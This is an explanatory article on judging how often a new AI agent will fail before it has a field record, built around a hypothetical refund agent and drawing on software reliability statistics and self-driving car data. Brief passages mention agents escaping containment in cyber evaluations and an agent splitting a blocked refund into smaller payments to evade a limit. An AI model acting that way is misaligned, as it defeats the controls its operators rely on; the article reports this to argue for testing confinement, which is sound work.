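# Evaluating new AI agents before they have a track record

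## What a track record is and what a new agent lacks

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the software, tools, permissions and memory that let it act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It may change files, send messages or move money along the way. Programmers already delegate much of their coding and code review to agents, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how a bank could have an agent approve loans.

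Any organisation that gives work to an AI agent needs to know how often the agent will get it wrong. For an employee, a machine or an older program, people usually estimate this from a track record, which is a count of successes and failures in real use, together with the number and kind of tasks attempted. A new agent has no track record, so developers and regulators have to judge it on other evidence at first, and then let it do small amounts of real work until it has one. Most of the concepts they need come from software reliability engineering, where engineers have spent decades estimating how often programs fail in use, including those in the protection systems of nuclear plants.

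### The refund agent and the basic terms

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer has built an agent to decide refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and pays or declines the refund. At full release it will decide 10,000 requests a day. A failure is a wrongful payment, meaning a refund the policy does not allow. One failure in 1,000 requests would mean ten wrongful payments a day.

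The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages the text it works from and runs its steps. Faults can arise from how these parts interact. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician then follows it, although no component has failed by itself. A track record therefore belongs to the whole agent, and the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent.

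Counting failures also requires a procedure for recognising them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls this procedure the oracle and keeps it separate from the failure itself, because a reviewer or an automated check can miss real failures and flag acceptable outcomes. For the refund agent, the oracle might be a trained clerk with the written policy. The retailer would also want to count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments, because an agent that declined every request would never make a wrongful payment. Other faults don't show in the outcome, such as opening another customer's account before paying the right sum. Huo and colleagues therefore argue that testers should examine the trajectory, which is the full log of reasoning steps, tool calls and results.

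Reliability is how dependably an agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, as distinct from what it can do at its best. The distinction matters because language models vary from run to run, and an agent may decline a request on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. Reliability also depends on the work. The operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions that an agent meets in real use, with their frequencies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, carry this concept over from conventional software, where the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. If *w* is the share of each kind of request and *q* is the agent's failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

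*p* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + …

### What a record has to contain

A usable track record needs a count of failures and a count of tasks, and both the agent and the mix of tasks must stay the same. If any of these conditions isn't met, the failure rate can look sound but be badly wrong.

Failures are hard to count because customers complain about refusals, but few complain about receiving money that the retailer did not owe them. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 wrongful payments in 100,000 requests and the finance team notices 40. The true failure rate is 0.2%, five times the recorded rate of 0.04%.

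Calculating a failure rate requires a count of tasks. Fifty wrongful payments are 0.5% of 10,000 requests but 0.01% of 500,000. Pan and colleagues show how the number of tasks changes the rate, using real data from California for December 2017 to November 2019. Companies that test self-driving cars there report "disengagements", occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
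|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

By raw count Waymo looks worst. Per mile it has the lowest rate of the four, and the rate for Zoox is about seven times as high. (A disengagement is not a crash, and the measure misses dangerous moments in which no one took over, so even the corrected ranking is a limited guide to safety.)

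An agent's failures belong in one count only if the agent stays the same. Say the refund agent makes 300 wrongful payments in 300,000 requests, the retailer then switches to a newer model, and the next 300,000 requests bring 1,500. The pooled failure rate is 0.3%, but the old agent's rate was 0.1% and the new one's is 0.5%. Using the pooled rate, the retailer would expect 900 wrongful payments in the next 300,000 requests instead of 1,500.

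When a developer is deciding how much more testing a repaired program needs, it is more cautious to keep the earlier failures and successes and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on this point.

A shift in the mix of tasks can do as much harm as a change of model. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 0.1% of claims about late parcels and 2% of claims about goods damaged in transit. In a quiet month, 95% of requests concern late parcels and 5% concern damage, so the overall rate is 0.195%, or about 20 wrongful payments a day. After a holiday, damage claims rise to 30% of requests, and the rate rises to 0.67%, or 67 a day, although the agent has not changed. Zhao points to a similar spread in test results from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou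 and colleagues: GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. For a hypothetical user who drew 90% of questions from the easier set, the weighted average would be about 87% correct answers. With the opposite mix, it would be about 59%.

Even a record with all four ingredients may contain less information than its size suggests. If fraudsters find a story that fools the agent and send it 200 times, the retailer sees 200 failures with a single cause. Zhao notes that 2,000 linked observations can provide much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to models that start each task in a fresh session, because agents that carry memory between tasks violate its assumption that tasks are independent.

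Records that meet these conditions are rare for agents of any age. Pan and colleagues find no public field dataset that links agents' failures to the amount of work they did and the versions in use. AI incident registries collect accounts of what went wrong, which help in working out causes, but they don't record how many tasks the agents performed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. An outsider may therefore find an agent with a year of service nearly as hard to judge as a new one.

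### Three substitutes for a record

Tests are the obvious substitute for a track record, but their results mean different things depending on why the tester chose the tasks. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults and so favours difficult cases, from acceptance testing, which samples tasks as they occur in use to estimate how often the system will fail. Suppose the retailer writes 500 deliberately tricky requests and the refund agent wrongly pays 50 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If all 10,000 daily requests were that tricky, the agent would make about 1,000 wrongful payments a day. If only 2% were, those requests would account for about 20. Ordinary requests would add an unknown number, which can't be estimated by reweighting the results because the test included no ordinary requests.

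The number of faults is also a poor guide. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes sampling according to the operational profile as established practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards. This method assumes that the test set statistically represents real use, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) adds that a claim of high reliability requires a large number of samples. Applying the method to an agent also assumes that the agent behaves the same way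 under test as it will at work.

**The record of a similar earlier agent** can stand in for the missing one if the new agent is no worse and does the same job. Regulators in other fields already accept arguments of this form. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the simplified American approval route for medical devices, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one on the market, and the French railway rule that a change must leave safety at least equivalent to what it was. They then work out how much such an argument can bear. Let *p*A be the old system's known failure rate and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability *c* the new rate is at most *p*A, and with probability 1 − *c* it could be anything up to 1. The worst expected rate is therefore

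*c* × *p*A + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*A)*c*

If the retailer's old refund agent failed on 0.1% of requests, or ten a day, and the retailer is 95% confident that the replacement is no worse, the bound is about 5.1%, or 510 wrongful payments a day. At 99% confidence it is about 110 a day, and it returns to ten only at 100%. The bound is this high because it allows for a replacement that fails on every request, which a short test would soon make very unlikely. Still, it shows that nearly all the risk comes from the small chance that the comparison is wrong, and the old agent's record does nothing to reduce that chance.

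The retailer might also test the new agent, taking the range of failure rates thought possible for the old system as its starting estimate. Littlewood and colleagues show that this gives an over-optimistic answer after successful tests, even if the new system is certainly better. A run of successes quickly rules out a very bad system but hardly counts against a slightly bad one. If the improvement turned a very bad system into a slightly bad one, the tests are more likely to miss the remaining fault.

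**Arguments from how the system is built and confined** need no record of past decisions. The retailer could place a rule outside the agent that blocks any refund above $50 and any second payment on the same order. 10,000 requests in a day could then cost at most $500,000, however badly the agent performs. The rule limits the damage, but the failure rate remains unknown. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, analyse a related case, in which engineers add an independent monitor that can step in. The combined system then fails only in cases where the original would have failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher than the original's, whatever that was.

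The argument holds only if the barrier works and the agent behaves the same way with the barrier in place. Both conditions fail if an agent responds to a blocked $80 refund by making two $40 payments on different orders. Pan and colleagues want permission checks to sit where the agent cannot switch them off, and they cite cyber evaluations in 2026 in which agents got past their nominal containment and affected real systems. Those tests ran with ordinary safeguards reduced or absent, so they tell us less about normal use, but they do show that confinement itself needs testing.

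### New agent, new setting, or both

The value of these substitutes depends on what is new. When a new agent takes over familiar work, past requests provide the shares *w* in the formula, and only the failure rates *q* are missing. The retailer may have years of refund requests decided by human clerks, and it can draw its test cases from them. But the requests may change. Zhao warns that attackers choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, and a phrase that reliably gets a refund from the agent will soon turn up more often than it did with clerks.

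A familiar agent in a new setting presents the opposite problem. If the refund agent moves to a travel company, its failure rates on some kinds of request may carry over, but the share of each kind is unknown, and some kinds, such as cancelled flights, will be new to it. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues can see why a critic would find this too strict, since small changes seldom reduce reliability radically and the old experience remains relevant, if a little less so.

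That judgement comes from conventional software and may be too lenient when applied to language models. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. The model is old and small, and this was the largest gap they found, but an assessor of agents still has less reason than an assessor of railway software to presume that a small change is harmless.

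When both the agent and the setting are new, there is no record of how common each kind of request is or how often the agent fails at it. A start-up that launches its first shop with its first refund agent can only test the agent against a guess at what customers will ask. The case for using the agent then has to rest mostly on confinement, because a limit on each payment holds whatever customers request.

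### The path to full release

In all three situations the developer gradually replaces assumptions with counted results. The retailer would first run the refund agent in a copy of its real systems, on past requests whose correct outcome it knows. Next, in internal deployment, the retailer's own staff use the agent for real work, and a person confirms each payment. A limited release then gives the agent a small share of live requests, perhaps 1%, while staff monitor its decisions and can switch it off. If the results hold up, the share grows until the agent handles all 10,000 requests a day. Huo and colleagues' checklist for organisations follows much the same order, from a full trial in a realistic test environment to monitored early use and then sustained operation. Progress is slow at first because an agent with 1% of requests decides only 100 a day, and so needs 100 days to collect the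 decisions that full release would produce in one. If the agent is updated during those months, the earlier decisions may no longer count.

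## How much a run without failures can prove

At 100 requests a day, the refund agent decides 3,000 requests in 30 days. Suppose it makes no wrongful payments in that time. This is strong evidence that it fails less often than once in 100 requests, because an agent with that failure rate would almost never get through 3,000 without a failure. It doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 requests would also get through 3,000 without a failure about 74% of the time.

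### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate. If each request is independent of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. By convention, the tester rejects any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Logarithms give a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

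*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this limit a 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% means that a tester who calculates this bound for many agents will set it too low for at most about one in 20 of them. It isn't the probability that this agent's failure rate lies under the bound. To calculate that, the tester would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely different failure rates were.

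| Requests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrongful payments a day at full release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | up to 1,391 |
| 300 | 0.99% | up to 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 |

Twenty successful refunds might make a persuasive demonstration, but they are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. After 3,000 successful refunds, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to ten wrongful payments a day.

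A stronger claim requires proportionally more testing. To be confident of no more than one wrongful payment a year, or one in 3.65 million requests, the retailer needs about 11 million requests without a failure, or three years' worth at full release. In general, the run without failures has to last about three times as long as the period in which the retailer will tolerate one failure.

If the agent fails during the test, the retailer can still support the claim of 1 in 1,000 by running more requests. It needs about 4,740 in total if one fails, and about 6,300 if two do. Requiring a perfect run would also often reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 requests has half the target failure rate, yet it would complete 3,000 requests without a failure only 22% of the time.

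### The limit on very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 showed how quickly the amount of testing needed becomes impossible when failures must be extremely rare. Their main example was civil aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

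They then ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The calculation treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start, gives more weight to the rates that fit the clean run, and averages over them. The chance that the program survives another *t* hours comes out as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. For a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have watched a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

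Littlewood and Strigini also look for other evidence that could supplement a run without failures. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. A good record for the development method adds little either. An assessor who started with no opinion about the method and saw ten projects succeed would still give the eleventh a one in 12 chance of falling short.

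Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Projecting how reliability would improve as faults were repaired didn't make the testing time practical either. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

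Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for AI agents. If a system receives few inputs in use and a tester can run each one quickly, testing can go much faster than real time. A system that gets one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They set this exception aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The refund agent is closer to the exception, since the retailer can run hundreds of copies at once.

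The supply of realistic requests and the work of grading the answers limit how much the retailer can test. A clerk who checks 30 decisions an hour could grade 3,000 in 100 hours, but 11 million would take about 180 years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster, but its own errors then limit the claim. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the oracle.

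The 2011 article also argues that the level of reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can gather. Other writers had often misread the pair as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. For the refund agent, it is feasible to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in a billion. Where a single failure would be a disaster, the pair's 1993 advice was to design the surroundings so that no one has to rely on such a low failure rate. For the retailer, that means limits outside the agent, such as the $50 cap on each refund.

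### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure formula to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

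Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and the miles needed to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. For the second calculation, they required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
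|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Detecting a smaller improvement would take even more driving, with 215 billion miles needed for cars that are 5% safer than people. In 2016 Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that 100 cars would cover in 12 years. The strongest evidence would therefore come only after wide release.

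Ten years later, that evidence exists for injuries but not yet for deaths. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 0.01 per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 0.21.

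The second percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have kept the number down, but even if the long-run average for this distance were nine crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%. Detecting a difference this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in the RAND table.

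Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but driving that far without a single death would show only that the cars were no worse than the average driver in 2013.

Waymo calculated these results itself, and the human crash rate it used for comparison is an estimate. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police, and adjusts for the streets its cars use most. The benchmark excludes freeways. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, crashes of the kind people normally report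 to police occurred 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower.

The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a crash rate 71% below the human one in Los Angeles but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to the human benchmark because the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking. That objection matters more to someone choosing between Waymo and an attentive driver in a new car than to a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo's cars replace existing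 traffic.

The RAND conclusion still holds because it concerned proof before release, and a company can only build a record this long by deploying the system. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

### When the bound fails

The 3/*n* bound is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and each of them could be false for the 3,000 requests the refund agent handled without a failure.

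Trials are not independent when failures share a cause, because those failures come in groups. Pan and colleagues found that monthly counts of disengagements in Waymo's older test data varied about twice as much as independent events would. When they allowed for the extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from zero. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the chance that a task fails given that the previous one failed.

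Suppose each failure by the refund agent has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in runs of about ten, separated by long stretches without any, and 3,000 requests without a failure support an upper bound of only about 1% on the failure rate, or 100 wrongful payments a day. Repeating test cases creates a similar problem. Testing the same 300 requests ten times can show whether the agent's answers vary, but it covers only 300 situations.

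**The right operational profile.** A test without failures gives the strongest evidence about the kinds of request that were common in it. If 5% of the 3,000 requests were about damaged goods, the agent has handled only 150 of them, and the bound on its failure rate for damage claims is about 2%. This is consistent with the overall bound of 0.1% as long as damage claims remain at 5% of requests. If they rise to 30% after a holiday, the overall bound rises to about 0.6%, or up to 60 wrongful payments a day.

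**The bound assumes that the finance team notices every failure.** If it catches only one wrongful payment in five, as in the earlier example, a record with no noticed failures bounds only the rate of failures the team would catch. The bound on all failures is five times as high, at 0.5%, or 50 a day.

If the retailer updates the agent every month and gives it 100 requests a day, each version decides at most about 3,000. Even if a version has no failures in that time, its record alone can't support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

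A trend across versions can show that an agent is improving without showing that the latest version is safe, because any update may introduce a new fault. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied the trend in Waymo's disengagements over 51 months, while the company kept updating its software. They trusted no single trend model and checked how well each one's forecasts had matched later results. A follow-up study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), nevertheless argues that extrapolating disengagements is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

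### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results. A retailer usually knows more, such as how an earlier agent performed or what an inspection of the design found. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor first states how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, which is called the prior. The assessor then multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance that an agent with that failure rate would produce the observed results, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

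The prior is hard to choose. Few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and a mathematically convenient prior may be more optimistic than anyone intended. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs.

Say the retailer is 50% confident, before any testing, that the refund agent fails on at most 1 in 10,000 requests. It has no view about the other 50%. It wants to claim that the agent fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the good half of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that still fits the stated belief. It puts the bad half just above 1 in 1,000, where the agent breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing the test. The two versions of the agent would complete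 3,000 requests without a failure 74.1% and 5.0% of the time. After a clean run, the retailer's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

(0.5 × 0.741) / (0.5 × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.050) ≈ 94%

The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives very different answers.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean requests | Clean requests needed for 95% confidence |
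|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

Trying to be cautious without this search can produce over-optimism, as the 2020 study warns. Suppose the retailer assigns the bad half of the probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10, which looks far more pessimistic than 1 in 1,000. The clean run almost rules out an agent that bad, so the calculated confidence rises to nearly 100%.

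Researchers have extended the method to cases where older evidence is only partly relevant. For a car that moves to a new area, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that the assessor give the car's earlier record reduced weight and combine it with results from the new area. If the refund agent moved to another shop and the retailer gave each old request half weight, the 3,000 old requests would count as 1,500, and the simple bound would double to 0.2%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work on software that has changed, and on using each stage's clean record to justify the next stage.

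The main objection to this approach is that the answer depends on the assessor's assumptions. In the table, the number of clean requests needed varies almost sevenfold with the starting belief, and no test result can settle which row is right. The weight given to an old record is just as open to dispute. For extreme claims, the conclusion depends nearly entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer would need to believe beforehand to accept, after only 1,000 clean hours, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test began.

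Dependence on the prior matters less for modest claims, because more testing can make up for a weaker prior. A sceptic who starts with 10% confidence in the refund agent reaches 95% after 5,710 requests without a failure, which takes 57 days at 100 a day. The retailer could publish the whole table rather than one row, so that readers can use their own prior. But a confident prior for a new agent usually comes from an earlier agent or from the design, and the weaknesses of that evidence also weaken the result.

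### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that only counts failures records a request the agent nearly got wrong the same way as one it handled safely. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those near misses. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most queries, but the more queries a model receives, the more likely it is that one of them has a high elicitation probability.

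In their method, the tester first estimates the elicitation probability of every query in a test set. The tester then applies a transformation from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, and fits a line to how the highest probabilities rise as queries become rarer. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

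Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 refund requests. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a wrongful payment, and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. A request as bad as the worst is ten times rarer than one as bad as the tenth worst, and its exponent is two-thirds as large. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again.

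| Number of requests | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

One run of each test request would almost certainly have produced no failures, and the zero-failure bound on the average failure rate across all requests would have been 0.3%. The forecast is for the single worst request, and it implies that within 100 days at full release the retailer should expect to receive one that extracts a wrongful payment about once in 15 attempts. A fraudster who found that request could use it again.

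Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict bad behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. Counting failures can't predict nearly that far ahead, but the forecasts depend on the line continuing beyond the data. An error in one estimate can also change the forecast severalfold. For example, if the tenth-worst refund request had a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for a million requests would be about 1 in 110 rather than 1 in 15.

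The test queries must also resemble those in real use, including the rare ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts could be improved by testing how well each curve fits, checking whether the test set captures the extreme cases, and adding estimates of uncertainty. They compare their method with searching directly for inputs that cause a failure. Such a search can find inputs so rare that no user would send them, and it can miss real dangers by searching among the wrong inputs. The two methods make different assumptions about which inputs matter, so a developer has reason to use both.

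The probability of a rare failure can be harder to estimate for an agent than for a plain language model. With a plain language model, a tester can often calculate the chance of a specific answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. An agent may make a wrongful payment after dozens of steps and tool calls, and many different sequences may lead to the same payment, so the retailer may have to estimate its probability by running the same request repeatedly. Measuring a chance of 1 in a million that way would take millions of runs for each request.

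Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast while the model is in use. The operator would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. The forecast would then rely partly on real queries instead of guesses about what users will send, but an attacker could still use a new trick before the forecast accounted for it.

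## Testing reliability before release

Suppose the retailer tests two refund agents on the same 1,000 past requests, running each request five times, and both agents decide correctly in 90% of runs. One agent is erratic and has a 90% chance of being right on each run of any request. The other is steady and is right every time on 900 requests and wrong every time on the other 100.

The steady agent is far more useful to the retailer. If its 100 failures are mostly damage claims without a photograph, the retailer can send those claims to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern, and customers can benefit from resubmitting invalid claims. If the agent pays an invalid claim 10% of the time, a customer who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting the money.

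### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures tell such agents apart. An agent's pass@*k* is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* runs of the same task, and its pass^*k* is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. For a task with success rate *p* and independent runs,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

The tester then averages each measure over all the tasks.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
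|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between 59% and 90%, and the average alone isn't enough to tell where in that range it falls. The gap widens with more runs. The erratic agent would have only a 12% chance of deciding the same request correctly 20 times in a row.

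The right measure depends on whether anyone checks the results. A programmer who can run a coding agent five times, test each result and keep one that works cares about pass@5. A refund goes out on the first attempt, so the retailer cares about pass^5. The erratic agent looks almost perfect by pass@5, although it gets one decision in ten wrong. Pan and colleagues also would count a run as a success only if it leaves the records in the right state and has no side effects. A run in which the refund agent pays the right customer twice would not count.

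### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show what happens when a customer words the request differently, or how much damage a failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), also covers these questions. It draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide reliability into four dimensions, and measures them in twelve ways.

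| Dimension | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the original success rate remains after tool faults, changes to the tools' interfaces, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined score for both |
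| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how severe the violations are when it doesn't |

An agent can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. If the refund agent reports 90% confidence in every decision and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. But a clerk can't use that confidence to find the wrong decisions, because it is the same for all of them.

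The formula for outcome consistency is

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p̂* − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two.

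Over many runs, the steady refund agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so the measure is only meaningful alongside the success rate. Using five runs per task also inflates the score slightly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2.

### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the part in which an agent handles refunds, bookings and cancellations for an airline. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used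 only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in how the model chooses words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. The team also gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats in the tools' interfaces. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the log for rule violations.

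Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The gain in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even the newest models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most models handled tool faults and altered interfaces well, yet many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task.

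Calibration and rule-following were the main exceptions. Recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier models, and their stated confidence matched their success rates much better. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, which is a concern for a retailer using an agent to handle refunds.

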